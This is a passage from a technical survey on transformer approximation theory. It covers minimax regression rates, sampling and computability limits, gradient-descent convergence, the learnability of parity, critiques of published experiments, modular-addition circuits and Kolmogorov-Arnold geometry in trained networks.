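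If these errors are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.03, the total is 0.08. A larger network can remove at most the 0.01 of approximation error, and it may increase the estimation error. The proofs built on Kolmogorov's theorem bound only the approximation error.

### From an approximation bound to a regression rate

The estimation error grows with the number of functions a network can compute, because a larger set is more likely to contain one that matches the noise by chance. A network with N weights of b bits each can compute at most 2^(Nb) functions, so its estimation error with m examples is at most of order Nb/m.

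Lai and Sun (2026), in *Standard Transformers Achieve the Minimax Rate in Nonparametric Regression with C^(s,λ) Targets*, carry out this argument for transformers. Their weights are real numbers, so they treat networks with nearly equal outputs as one function and count what remains. A Hölder target with exponent β and dτ input numbers needs N of order ε^(−dτ/β). Up to logarithmic factors, this gives

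mean squared error ≤ constant · ( ε² + ε^(−dτ/β) / m )

Enlarging the network shrinks the first term and increases the second. Choosing the size that makes them equal gives an error of order m^(−2β/(2β+dτ)). For a Lipschitz target with six inputs and a million examples, that size is about 32,000 weights and the mean squared error is 0.03, ignoring constants.

Up to logarithmic factors, no method can guarantee a faster rate for all targets in this class. Statisticians call this limit the minimax rate.

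Jiao and colleagues had earlier obtained the slower rate m^(−β/(β+dτ)). They bounded the estimation error using the VC dimension, and the best known bound on the VC dimension grows like N² when a network contains exponentials, such as those in softmax. The second term in the sum is then N²/m instead of N/m. They call their rate suboptimal and attribute this to the loose VC dimension bound.

They also allow the examples to depend on one another, such as overlapping windows of τ tokens cut from one long series of measurements. A mixing coefficient measures how much knowledge of the past can change the probabilities of events at least k steps later, and the rate depends on how fast this coefficient falls as k grows. The table gives the rates for Lipschitz targets with six inputs, omitting logarithmic factors.

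| Theorem | Training data | Mean squared error | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and Sun | independent | m^(−1/4) | 16 times as much |
| Jiao and colleagues | independent, or mixing exponentially fast | m^(−1/7) | 128 times |
| Jiao and colleagues | mixing like 1/k² | m^(−1/11) | 2,048 times |
| Jiao and colleagues | mixing like 1/k | m^(−1/15) | 32,768 times |

For the toy sequence with 32 inputs, halving the error takes 131,072 times as much data at the minimax rate and 8.6 billion times as much at the slower one. Smoother targets need less data. Lai and Sun also cover targets with higher derivatives, and with six inputs and smoothness 3, four times as much data is enough to halve the error.

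Jiao and colleagues' bound contains a factor of (log m)³, which matters in practice because m^(−1/7)·(log m)³ increases until m reaches about 1.3 billion. Their theorem also requires the inputs to have a bounded probability density, which rules out text from a finite vocabulary.

### Which networks the rates describe

Jiao and colleagues derive their rate from the grid construction with Kajitsuka and Sato's attention, not from their Kolmogorov-based network. Lai and Sun use τ attention layers, the first of which has 5,103 heads for three tokens of two numbers each, so their transformer is not small.

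Their weights can be as large as m^4.75 in the six-input example, or 3 × 10^28 for a million examples. This has little effect, because the count depends on the largest weight only through its logarithm. The argument is harder to apply to Kajitsuka and Sato's construction, because the gaps that construction guarantees between sequences are so small that the number of digits in a weight could exceed the number of weights. Using the VC dimension requires no limit on the weights but gives a slower rate.

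Schmidt-Hieber's code needs far fewer digits per weight because its smallest gap is a power of ε, so the number of digits grows only like a power of log(1/ε). The counting argument therefore suggests that the single-head Kolmogorov-based ReLU transformer also reaches the minimax rate for Hölder targets. Jiao and colleagues do not derive a regression rate for it.

Putting the table into the digits of a few weights does not reduce the number of samples needed, because the number of bits stays the same. With super-expressive activations, this argument gives no bound on the estimation error at all, because a fixed-size network that can match any list of values can also match all the noise in the training examples.

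Both regression theorems assume that training returns f_fit, the exact best fit. *Computability of Optimizers* (2023) proves that, for a certain small network with one hidden layer, no algorithm can compute the loss-minimising weights. This result is about the weights, not the function they produce, and a nearly best fit would usually be good enough for a regression bound. But neither regression theorem shows that gradient descent finds even a nearly best fit.

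### Approximation that allows for finite data

*Statistically Meaningful Approximation* (Wei, Chen and Ma, 2021) includes the number of examples in the definition of approximation. For every target in the class, the network that minimises a suitable training loss on n random examples must have an error of at most ε with probability 0.99. The definition covers both approximation and estimation, but not optimisation.

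For yes/no targets, they use a margin: the smallest change to the weights that makes the network's answer on an input wrong. Suppose some network answers almost all inputs correctly with a margin of at least γ, and the absolute values of its p weights add up to at most α. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of examples that suffices is

(1/ε²) · ( α²·log p / γ² + 1 )

The bound depends on the network's size only through log p, so a very large network can learn from few examples if its answers are robust. Wei and colleagues prove that encoder–decoder transformers can approximate Turing machines, the standard abstract model of a computer, in this sense. For a machine that runs for at most T steps, the number of examples needed grows only as a power of log T, whereas existing bounds for earlier constructions would grow at least in proportion to T.

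The six-step network built from Kolmogorov's theorem is not robust. In the example with six inputs and seven binary digits, it multiplies the code by about 10^20, so a change of about 10^(−20) before that step selects a different table entry. The ratio α/γ is at least 10^20, and the sample size in the formula is at least 10^40, far more than the 4.4 trillion cells in the table. Fewer examples may be enough, since the formula is only a sufficient condition, but it gives no useful guarantee for this network.

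### The sampling gap

Knowing that a small network approximates the target does not make the target easy to find. Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, consider all functions of d variables that ReLU feed-forward networks with n weights can approximate to within n^(−α), for every n. An algorithm may use m exact values of the function in any way, including at random. If the networks have at most L layers, with L at least 3, and their weights may grow like n^θ, the best guaranteed maximum error falls like m to the power −r, where

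r = (1/d) · α / (α + θL + ⌊L/2⌋)

and ⌊L/2⌋ is L/2 rounded down. For six variables, three layers, bounded weights and α = 1, r is 1/12. Ignoring constants, 100 weights are enough for an error of 0.01, but guaranteeing that error takes about 10^24 samples. Even for very large α, r stays below 1/d. With unlimited depth it is zero.

Learning from samples is difficult because a small ReLU network can compute a narrow spike, a function that is zero except in a tiny region. If no sample falls in that region, the learning algorithm cannot distinguish the spike from the zero function.

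The theorem covers only feed-forward networks, but a transformer with one layer and one head can also produce a spike narrow enough for samples to miss. The first feed-forward block computes each token's distance from a chosen value, attention with equal weights averages these distances, and the second block returns 1 when the average is zero and falls to 0 beyond a small threshold. If the weights are unbounded, this threshold can be arbitrarily small. So no finite number of samples guarantees a maximum error below 1/2 for every function that this fixed small network can compute.

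Grohs and Voigtlaender point out that polynomials have no such gap, since samples can fully achieve the polynomial approximation rate for the corresponding smooth functions. Bernstein's inequality suggests why, since it bounds a polynomial's slope and so rules out a tall spike between closely spaced samples. Hölder classes also limit how tall a narrow spike can be, which is why the regression theorems can cover them.

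The gap is smaller for the root-mean-square error, because a narrow spike adds little to it. For α = 1, there is an algorithm whose error is guaranteed to shrink at least as fast as m^(−1/4) in any number of variables, so an error of 0.01 takes about 10^8 samples. As α grows, the guaranteed rate approaches m^(−1/2). This result again shows only that an algorithm exists, and it may be far too slow to run.

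### Networks that no algorithm can compute

Even unlimited computing time does not always help. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2021), in *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, study the reconstruction of a signal from fewer measurements than unknowns, as in some medical scans. A standard method picks, among the signals consistent with the measurements, one that minimises a weighted sum of absolute values. They prove that accurate neural networks for such problems exist. For any whole number K above 2, however, there are families of these problems with three properties:

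- No training algorithm, even a randomised one, can produce a network correct to K digits with probability above 1/2.
- Some algorithm produces K−1 correct digits, but any such algorithm needs arbitrarily many training data.
- Some algorithm produces K−2 correct digits from as few training data as we like to specify.

The theorem assumes that the algorithm receives the numbers in each problem only as approximations, though to any accuracy it requests. This can make a problem unsolvable. Suppose, for example, that we want to minimise |x_1| + |x_2| subject to x_1 + (1+δ)·x_2 = 1. If δ is slightly positive, the solution is close to (0, 1), and if δ is slightly negative, it is (1, 0). An algorithm that keeps receiving 0 as its approximation to δ must eventually stop and give an answer. The approximations it has received are still consistent with tiny values of δ of either sign, and for at least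 one sign its answer is badly wrong.

Colbrook and colleagues state the theorem for feed-forward networks, but a transformer would not help in this example because the input lacks the necessary information. The obstacle arises only in some problems. For a Hölder target with a known constant, a fine enough table of values gives any desired accuracy. *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* also gives conditions, typical of magnetic resonance imaging, under which an algorithm produces accurate and stable networks.

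*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) shows that, for many simple classification problems, training ReLU networks with a fixed architecture produces networks that are either inaccurate or unstable, although networks that are both accurate and stable exist.

### Gradient descent on one-layer transformers

Theorems about gradient descent exist for transformers, but mostly for very simplified ones. According to *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026), nearly all results for softmax attention concern a single layer, and the two known multilayer analyses train the layers one at a time.

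In *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train a one-layer transformer to copy a teacher. For each position, the teacher averages K tokens at fixed positions, multiplies the result by a matrix, and then applies ReLU, a variant of ReLU, or no activation function. The transformer's attention scores depend only on positions, the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, and the loss is an average over all possible data, so there is no estimation error. After T steps, the loss exceeds the best possible value by an amount of order 1/T, with matching upper and lower bounds.

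The six-step network also averages tokens, but gradient descent has nothing to learn in its attention layer. The difficult parts are its two feed-forward blocks, which the teacher does not have.

Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Gradient Descent for Shallow Transformers*, keep softmax and use a finite set of examples. After each step, they move the weights back to a small neighbourhood of their random starting values, where the network is almost linear in its weights. For h heads, T steps and n examples, the average training loss is at most of order

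D²/√T + √( D·log(n/δ) / h ) + √( D³/h )

The terms measure incomplete optimisation, limited width, and the departure from linearity. D is the token length plus a logarithm of the number of heads, and δ is a small failure probability. None of the terms depends on the sequence length, because softmax weights sum to 1, which keeps the gradients bounded.

The number of heads needed is large. With tokens of four numbers and a million heads, D is about 22 and the last term is about 0.1, ignoring constants. Reducing the first term to 0.1 takes about 25 million steps. The target must also belong to a class that such nearly linear networks represent well. Weights that stay close to their starting values cannot reach the 10^20 that the six-step network needs.

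*On the Convergence of Gradient Descent on Learning Transformers with Residual Connections* (2025) studies a closer architecture, with one layer, one head, a feed-forward block and residual connections. With suitable starting weights, each step of gradient descent shrinks the training error by at least a constant factor, which depends on the smallest and largest singular values of the attention layer's output. Averaging in the attention layer makes all tokens in a sequence equal, which pushes the smallest singular value towards zero unless a residual connection preserves the original tokens.

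*Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) states that most convergence proofs for softmax attention concern tasks that attention solves by selecting a few tokens. The Kolmogorov constructions do not select tokens, and none of these proofs shows that gradient descent finds such a construction.

### Parity: easy to represent, hard to learn

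The parity of a string of n bits is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. It has the form in Kolmogorov's theorem, since it equals g(x_1 + … + x_n), where g zigzags between 0 at even numbers and 1 at odd ones. The inner functions are the identity, so all the complexity is in the outer function g.

For any fixed input length n, a transformer with one layer and one head can compute parity exactly. Attention with equal weights averages the bits, and a feed-forward block with about n ReLU units computes parity from the average. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) prove in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* that no one-layer transformer of fixed size computes parity at every length, so the block has to grow with n.

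Their proof uses average sensitivity, the number of bits whose flipping changes the answer, averaged over all inputs. For parity on n bits, it is n. In a one-layer transformer, once we fix the last bit, each output of a head is a ratio of two linear functions of the other bits. The answer then depends on a fixed number of polynomial inequalities in these functions, and a theorem by Daniel Kane limits the average sensitivity of such inequalities to about √n, up to logarithmic factors. Kozachinskiy and colleagues also construct a four-layer transformer of fixed size that computes parity at every length, using ordinary softmax and no layer normalisation.

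Such weights may exist but be nearly impossible to find. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) studies transformers that output 1 or −1 and are more than 12 times as wide as they are deep. On long enough inputs, shifting all the weights by a tiny random amount changes the output by a mean squared amount of at least the average sensitivity divided by n, minus a term that shrinks exponentially with the width. For parity this bound is close to 1, which is the error of a network that always outputs 0. Weights that compute parity therefore lie in an extremely narrow valley of the loss. For majority, which is whether more than half the bits are ones, the average sensitivity is only about √n, so the bound becomes negligible for long inputs.

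The one-layer construction is brittle in the same way. If 500 of 1,000 bits are ones, multiplying the average by 1.002 changes the count to 501 and reverses the answer.

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, examine how much of a transformer's weight space computes a given Boolean function. Suppose the transformer has width D and L layers, and fewer than n^((D−1)/(2L) − 5) strings of length n have the property that flipping any single bit leaves the function's value unchanged. Then the weights that compute the function at all lengths with a fixed margin have volume zero, so random initial weights almost surely fall outside this set. The result covers parity, which has no such strings, but not majority, which has exponentially many.

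Kövér and colleagues conclude that transformers cannot learn functions below this threshold. Their result also excludes the function that returns the first bit, which Hahn and Rofin list among those that transformers learn well. Both can hold because the theorem requires one set of weights to work at every length. For a width of 768 and 12 layers, the threshold is about n^27, which exceeds the total number of strings until n passes 200.

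For inputs of a single length, if some weights give every correct answer with a margin, small changes to them leave every answer correct, so the weights that work occupy a positive volume. That volume can still be tiny. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) reports that none of 10 million transformers with random weights computed parity on strings of five bits. LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, computed it often enough that 10 million with random weights would include more than a hundred that do.

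## Experiments on trained networks

Training may find weights that are far from the best the network could have. Jiang and Li, as well as Yu and colleagues, nevertheless use training error, the error of a trained network on its own training examples, to estimate the approximation error in several experiments. This estimate is too high if training stops at poor weights, and too low if the network has memorised the examples, since the approximation error covers every possible input.

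### Tasks with a known attention pattern

Jiang and Li trained transformers with one layer and one head on three small tasks that fit the form in their theorem.

- **Nearest point.** Each of six tokens holds two points in the plane, u and v. The output at each position is the v, from any of the tokens, that lies nearest to that position's u.
- **Centre of gravity.** Each token holds a point and its mass, and a marker token opens each group of points. At the marker, the output is the distance from the origin to the group's centre of gravity. At every other position, it is the distance from the origin to that position's own point.
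- **Selection.** Each of eight tokens holds a point and three position numbers. The output is the average of the three points at those positions.

Good attention patterns for these tasks are easy to write down. For the nearest point, the score can be a large multiple of −|u − v|², as for the nearest measurement, and here it takes three products. For the centre of gravity, using the logarithm of the mass as the score gives weights exactly proportional to mass within each group.

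The trained networks learned these patterns. On the inputs Jiang and Li plotted, attention linked each u to its nearest v, and the marker tokens weighted the points in their group approximately by mass. In the selection task, the weights were close to the correct values of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

Jiang and Li also checked that F(f(x)) in the trained networks matched the same function in the target. Any network that is accurate on sequences of identical tokens must pass this test, because averaging equal values leaves them unchanged. The match is therefore weak evidence about attention, but it suggests that the networks remain accurate on these sequences, which random sampling almost never produces.

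These results are encouraging for the idea that training can find a simple ρ when one exists, but they are not evidence for the representation built from Kolmogorov's theorem. In that representation, the attention weights depend only on token positions and the feed-forward blocks do the remaining computation.

### Singular values and head size

In another experiment, Jiang and Li tested the approximation rate on targets with chosen singular values, which they built by making ρ a sum of products of sine functions. F and f returned their inputs unchanged, and each sequence contained 16 random numbers between 0 and 1. The query length m_h ranged from 1 to 16, and the feed-forward blocks were large enough that m_h should be the main limit on accuracy.

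The training error fell faster when the singular values fell faster, in line with the predicted rate m_h^(−(2α−1)). For a given m_h, targets of higher rank had larger errors. The rank is meaningful here because the sines average to zero, so softmax cannot cancel any part of ρ.

This agreement does not show which exponent is right for the average absolute error. If the plotted error is a mean squared error, as in their comparison with recurrent networks, the corrected derivation also gives the exponent 2α−1.

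Jiang and Li trained the image transformer ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, varying the size m_h of each of its 12 heads from 1 to 64. The training error fell roughly like m_h^(−0.27), so halving the error takes heads about 13 times as large. They also computed the singular values of the matrix of attention scores for many images. The pattern of these values stabilized as m_h grew, from which they conclude that the target has a low-rank structure.

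The error falls too slowly to fit this conclusion well. If 0.27 is the theorem's exponent 2α−1, then α is about 0.64. With singular values k^(−0.64), 28 percent of the sum of their squares would lie beyond the first 64. With the corrected exponent α−1/2, α is 0.77 and the share is 8 percent.

It is also doubtful that the theorem explains the exponent. The theorem concerns one head in one layer, but ViT-B/16 has 12 layers of 12 heads. In the standard design, the size of a head also sets the length of its value vectors, so a larger head passes on more information as well as computing more flexible scores. The extra information alone could reduce the error.

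There are several reasons why low-rank scores in a trained network do not establish the rank of the target:

- A head of size m_h can only produce scores of rank m_h or less, whatever the target.
- Many different choices of F, f and ρ represent the same target, and ρ can have rank 1 for every continuous target if F does the work.
- In a deep network, the later heads score the outputs of earlier layers, so no single head's scores correspond to the ρ of the whole target.
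- The score matrix for one image can have a low rank even if the scoring function does not. Suppose the tokens of each image vary in only two directions, but the directions differ between images. Each matrix then has a rank of at most 2, while the function may need many more products to cover all the images.

### Reordering the inputs

According to Jiang and Li, the theorem also predicts that the complexity measures stay the same when we apply the same reordering to every input sequence and leave the outputs unchanged. Their explanation is that position-encoded tokens lie in separate regions, and f and ρ can exchange their formulas between regions.

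This is true up to a constant. Suppose a function takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 on four successive regions, and reordering changes these to 0, 3, 1 and 2. The function then rises by 3 instead of 1 across the first gap, so it is three times as steep there.

Jiang and Li tested the prediction by moving the first ten tokens of every sequence to the end.

| Task | Original order | Reordered |
|---|---|---|
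| Image classification on CIFAR-10 (accuracy) | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| English–German translation (BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations) | 26.85 | 25.91 |

They describe the performance as unaffected, although the share of misclassified images doubled from 2 to 4 percent. For the image transformer, this increase comes from training or from chance variation between runs, not from approximation error. The standard design has a trainable position vector for each position, and rearranging these vectors in the same way as the tokens undoes the reordering exactly. The best possible error is therefore the same with and without the reordering.

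The test was also mild, because the networks started from weights trained on the original data and all but the ten moved tokens kept their order. It did not measure how well the networks would learn from scratch with a random reordering.

### Comparison with recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence from left to right and summarizes it in a list of numbers h, its hidden state. In the linear version that Jiang and Li study, the network computes h(t) = W·h(t−1) + U·x(t) and outputs a weighted sum of the entries of h(t). For a target that sums the past inputs with fixed weights, they cite a previously proved approximation rate that depends on how fast these weights decay with distance.

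They compared a recurrent network with 128 hidden numbers and a transformer with one layer and one head on sequences of 32 numbers. The main target is

H_t = x(t) + e^(−1)·x(t−1) + e^(−2)·x(t−2) + …

One variant exchanges the first ten inputs with the last ten. Another mixes neighbouring inputs with a random filter of length 5. A third uses a target whose weights are random numbers between 0 and 1 instead of decaying. The table gives the mean squared errors.

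| Target | Recurrent network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Decaying weights | 1.0 × 10^(−7) | 2.2 × 10^(−5) |
| Decaying weights, inputs reordered | 0.036 | 2.5 × 10^(−5) |
| Decaying weights, inputs mixed | 1.6 × 10^(−7) | 2.4 × 10^(−4) |
| Random weights | 5.58 | 5.4 × 10^(−4) |
| Random weights, inputs reordered | 5.24 | 5.4 × 10^(−4) |

The recurrent network does best on the original target, which it can represent exactly with a single hidden number, h(t) = h(t−1)/e + x(t).

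Reordering makes the network's task impossible, because it must give the first output before it reads the input on which that output depends, now at position 23. Even a perfect recurrent network that replaces each unseen input by its average has a mean squared error of about 0.030, so most of the measured 0.036 is unavoidable and is a real approximation error.

The transformer avoids the problem because every position can attend to the whole sequence. A transformer whose positions attend only to earlier ones, as in language models that generate text, would have the same minimum error of 0.030. The comparison therefore partly reflects whether a network can look ahead.

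The recurrent network's result looks even worse for random weights, but for a different reason. A network with 32 hidden numbers can store the last 32 inputs and combine them with any weights, so a network with 128 can represent this target exactly. The measured error of 5.58 is roughly the error from returning the same constant at every position, which is about 5.8 for typical random weights. Training failed almost completely, so the error does not show what the network can represent.

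Mixing increased the transformer's error 11-fold but barely affected the recurrent network, which only has to remember a few more inputs. Jiang and Li attribute this to an increase in the rank of ρ. Another possible reason is that softmax weights are always positive. If the random filter has negative entries, some inputs need negative weights, and the feed-forward blocks would have to do the subtraction. An experiment with one random filter cannot distinguish these explanations.

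### Sums of maxima

Yu and colleagues tested their theorem on the number of heads with a target that adds up four maxima:

y = max_t a_1·x(t) + … + max_t a_4·x(t)

Each token x(t) consists of four random numbers, and a_1 to a_4 are fixed vectors. One head with sharp attention can find one maximum, so four heads are enough. The transformers had one attention layer with one to five heads, and the sequences had 8 to 128 tokens. Yu and colleagues trained on 8,000 examples and measured the error on 2,000 new ones. They divided the mean squared error by the variance of the target, so always predicting the average gives an error of 1.

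The table shows the results for 128 tokens, along with three variants of the experiment. The second column gives the average over several training runs.

| Heads | Four maxima, 8 numbers per head | Four maxima, about 32 numbers in total | Three maxima, fixed total | Four maxima, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.145 | 0.030 | 0.023 | 4.3 × 10^(−4) |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.0011 | 3.8 × 10^(−6) |
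| 3 | 0.0016 | 4.8 × 10^(−4) | 2.1 × 10^(−7) | 3.5 × 10^(−6) |
| 4 | 5.2 × 10^(−6) | 5.7 × 10^(−7) | 3.5 × 10^(−7) | 6.0 × 10^(−6) |
| 5 | 4.0 × 10^(−6) | 2.7 × 10^(−7) | not tested | 5.3 × 10^(−6) |

The error drops sharply when the number of heads reaches the number of maxima. In the second column, going from three heads to four reduces it about 300-fold, and a fifth head changes little. The drop also occurs when the total width stays about the same, so network size alone does not explain it. With three maxima, the drop occurs at three heads. With two layers, it occurs at two heads per layer, as we would expect if the maxima can be divided among heads in different layers.

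With fewer than four heads, longer sequences generally give larger errors. With four heads, however, the average error is smaller at 128 tokens than at 8. Yu and colleagues suggest that on short sequences, training sometimes finds a solution that generalises less well because the feed-forward block memorises the sequence. Some runs also end with large errors, and with four heads and eight tokens the standard deviation between runs is more than twice the average error.

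These experiments support the theorem's upper bound, under which small networks with enough heads are accurate. Memorising the training data cannot explain such small errors on new examples.

The lower bound explains less, because the sharpest drop is in a range where it gives no information. With 8 numbers per head and 128 tokens, its exponent k is 1.8 for one head and 0.4 for two, but negative for three. The bound also assumes weights of at most 1 and applies to the maximum error, whereas the trained weights are unrestricted and the experiment measures an average error. A simpler explanation is that three sharp heads locate only three of the four maxima, and training does not produce a good workaround.

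### Retrieval and image classification

Yu and colleagues looked for the same effect on real data. For text retrieval, they used MS MARCO, a collection of search queries and passages. A two-layer transformer had to pick the right passage from 8 to 64 candidates, most of them chosen to be misleading. For images, they trained a four-layer transformer on CIFAR-10 and padded the images with a border to get longer sequences. Each head had dimension 32 in the retrieval task and 16 in the image task.

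Training accuracy falls with sequence length when there are few heads, but this drop almost disappears near 12 heads for retrieval and near 10 for images. Yu and colleagues interpret these head counts as the intrinsic dimension D of the tasks, the counterpart of the number of maxima. They chose training accuracy to separate what the network can express from problems caused by limited data. Accuracy on new examples follows a different pattern, and the table shows both accuracies for the longest sequences.

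| Heads | Retrieval, 64 passages: training | Retrieval: new queries | Images, 1,025 tokens: training | Images: new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.4% | 12.6% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 28.6% | 13.7% | 50.8% | 48.5% |
| 4 | 58.0% | 11.4% | 65.8% | 55.3% |
| 8 | 93.2% | 9.8% | 90.2% | 56.2% |
| 12 | 99.1% | 9.0% | 98.6% | 53.2% |
| 16 | 99.6% | 8.8% | 99.6% | 48.5% |

In the retrieval task, the network with 12 heads answers almost all of the 28,000 training queries correctly but only 9 percent of new ones, fewer than with a single head, because it has memorised its training queries. The change near 12 heads may mark the size at which a network can memorise its training queries for every sequence length. Each head adds 32 numbers to the network's width, so the attention layers have 144 times as many weights with 12 heads as with one, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of more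 heads from that of more weights.

The image results have similar problems. Accuracy on new images still falls with sequence length for every number of heads, from about 70 to 53 percent with 12 heads. Training accuracy stops depending on length only near 100 percent, where it has little room to vary.

Yu and colleagues also use a score that becomes positive when a longer sequence gives a smaller training error than a shorter one. The score first becomes positive at ten heads, where accuracy rises from 96.5 percent at 577 tokens to 96.7 percent at 1,025. This difference is within the variation between runs.

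Their lower bound gives almost no information at these head sizes. With s heads of n numbers each, it is informative only for sequences longer than 4((n+2)s + D). With n = 32, even one head and D = 2 require more than 144 passages, and the longest sequence had 64. With n = 16 and D = 10, eight heads require more than 616 tokens. Only the 1,025-token images exceed this, and k is then about 0.7. The theorem also covers only one-layer transformers, while the trained networks have two and four layers.

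Yu and colleagues fit the retrieval errors with a formula in which the logarithm of the error falls in proportion to h/T^0.25, where h is the number of heads and T the number of passages. They call this highly consistent with the theorem. But for a fixed number of parameters and long sequences, the lower bound gives h/T. Going from 8 to 64 passages with the same number of heads reduces h/T by a factor of 8, but h/T^0.25 by a factor of only 1.7.

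Interpreting 12 and 10 as intrinsic dimensions also conflicts with the paper's conjecture that, in deeper networks, the number of layers times the number of heads must be at least D. By that rule, the thresholds would suggest dimensions of about 24 and 40.

### Networks that learn modular addition

The experiments so far compare errors, but researchers can also take a trained network apart to work out how it computes its answers. They have done this most thoroughly for addition modulo a prime number such as 113, where we add two numbers and subtract 113 if the result is 113 or more, so 57 + 98 gives 42.

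In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with four heads on about 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised the training pairs and got most of the others wrong. Much later in training, it began to answer those correctly too.

The network had learned a method based on trigonometry. It places each number n on a circle at the angle wn, where w is a multiple of 2π/113, and uses identities such as

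cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

to find the angle of the sum. The score for each possible answer c is then proportional to cos(w(a+b−c)), which is largest when c is the correct answer. With a single circle, the correct answer beats its closest rival by only 0.0015, so the network uses several circles with different values of w.

Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed in the same year that the method can change with the training settings, such as the width of the network and how far attention can depart from equal weights. When attention only averages the tokens, the network uses the midpoint of the two points on the circle:

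midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) · ( cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2) )

The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the feed-forward block can compute the answer from the line's direction. The method fails when the two points are nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre and its direction is hard to determine, but other circles make up for this.

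This second method has the structure of Kolmogorov's formula. The network applies functions to each token separately, attention adds up the results, and the feed-forward block computes the answer from the sums. The six-step transformer of Jiao and colleagues has the same structure, but its sums would give each pair a code, such as 057098 for 57 and 98, and it would look up the answer in a table with one entry for each pair. Seeing 57 + 98 in training would not help it with 56 + 99, which has a different code. On the circle, both pairs have midpoints on the same line, so what the network learns from one also applies to the other.

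An even simpler solution is to represent each number by its own value, so that attention adds the values and the feed-forward block only has to subtract 113 where necessary. A very small network can do this, but training produced the circles instead. We therefore can't predict which representation training will produce just from knowing the simplest one.

### Searching for the geometry of Kolmogorov's theorem

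A few researchers have looked directly for traces of Kolmogorov's construction in trained networks. Michael Freedman proposed the idea in *The Proof of Kolmogorov-Arnold May Illuminate Neural Network Learning* (2024). It concerns the Jacobian of the inner functions, the matrix of slopes describing how each inner sum changes with each input.

In the proof for two variables, the inner sums have an unusual Jacobian. We can see this at the point (0.25, 0.62) in the first round of the construction. The point lies inside squares of families 1, 4 and 5, where the inner sums are constant, so these three rows of the Jacobian are zero. In family 2, only y falls into a gap, and the inner sum rises with y at a slope of 14.1. In family 3, only x does, with a slope of 10. The Jacobian is therefore

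| Family | Slope in x | Slope in y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

Any two rows form a two-by-two matrix, whose determinant is called a minor. Of the ten minors here, only the one from rows 2 and 3 is not zero. Freedman proposed checking whether training concentrates the minors of a network in the same way.

Freedman and Mulligan (2025), in *Spontaneous Kolmogorov-Arnold Geometry in Shallow MLPs*, carried out this search in feed-forward networks with one hidden layer, using functions of three variables. They looked for rows that are nearly zero at some inputs but not at others, and for a few very large minors among many small ones. To measure the concentration, they divided the sum of the absolute values of the minors by the square root of the sum of their squares. This participation ratio is 1 if only one minor is nonzero and √10,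 or about 3.2, if ten minors are equally large and the rest are zero.

Freedman and Mulligan found that both features often develop during training, mainly for functions of intermediate difficulty. Their main example is the parity function, a version of exclusive or. The features were weaker or absent when the function was very easy or too hard for the network to learn. In early tests, penalizing this geometry could prevent the network from learning. They have not yet shown that encouraging it speeds up learning.

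The resemblance to Kolmogorov's theorem is partial, however. The trained networks use GeLU, a smooth variant of ReLU, which produces a nearly zero row whenever a unit's input is strongly negative, so we would expect some such rows in any network of this type. In the ideal construction with three variables, at most three rows can be nonzero at any point, even with 16 hidden units.

Unlike Kolmogorov's inner functions, the first layer of these networks adapts to the target, and the last layer is only a weighted sum. Freedman and Mulligan suggest that the slopes in the first layer grow so large during training because the last layer cannot contribute any of the irregularity.

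In *Scale-Agnostic Kolmogorov-Arnold Geometry in Neural Networks*, Vanherreweghe, Freedman and Adams (2025) extended the search to MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 64, 128 or 256 units, five times for each size, and compared them with the same networks before training. The minors were more concentrated after training, especially in the first layer and in the wider networks, although all sizes reached about 98 percent accuracy.

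The concentration was similar for neighbouring pixels and for pixels at least 14 apart. It also appeared at every size when pixels were sampled from discs with radii of 7 to 28 around a random pixel. But the images are only 28 pixels wide, so the largest discs cover most or all of the image and do not test different scales.

Kolmogorov's theorem would need at least 1,569 hidden units for 784 variables. With 256 units or fewer, the first layer must send many different images to the same values, which Kolmogorov's inner functions never do. The networks share a statistical pattern in the slopes with Kolmogorov's construction, but not the property that makes the representation possible.

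The pattern also does not measure how well a network has learned. When Vanherreweghe and colleagues randomly shifted the training images by up to four pixels, the concentration fell by about 30 percent, but accuracy fell only from 98 to 96 percent. They also report that Freedman and Mulligan found extremely high concentration in networks trained on random or blank data. It is still unknown whether the geometry helps learning or merely accompanies it, and Vanherreweghe and colleagues propose testing this with experiments that encourage or suppress the geometry.

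None of these studies tested a transformer. Vanherreweghe and colleagues list attention-based models among the next steps. *A Class of Rényi-based Concentration Metrics for Kolmogorov-Arnold Geometry in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) develops more measures of concentration, again for feed-forward networks with one hidden layer.

The same method would not detect the six-step transformer even if training produced it. Its first feed-forward block extracts digits with the floor function, whose slope is zero almost everywhere, so all the minors are zero and the participation ratio is undefined (0/0).
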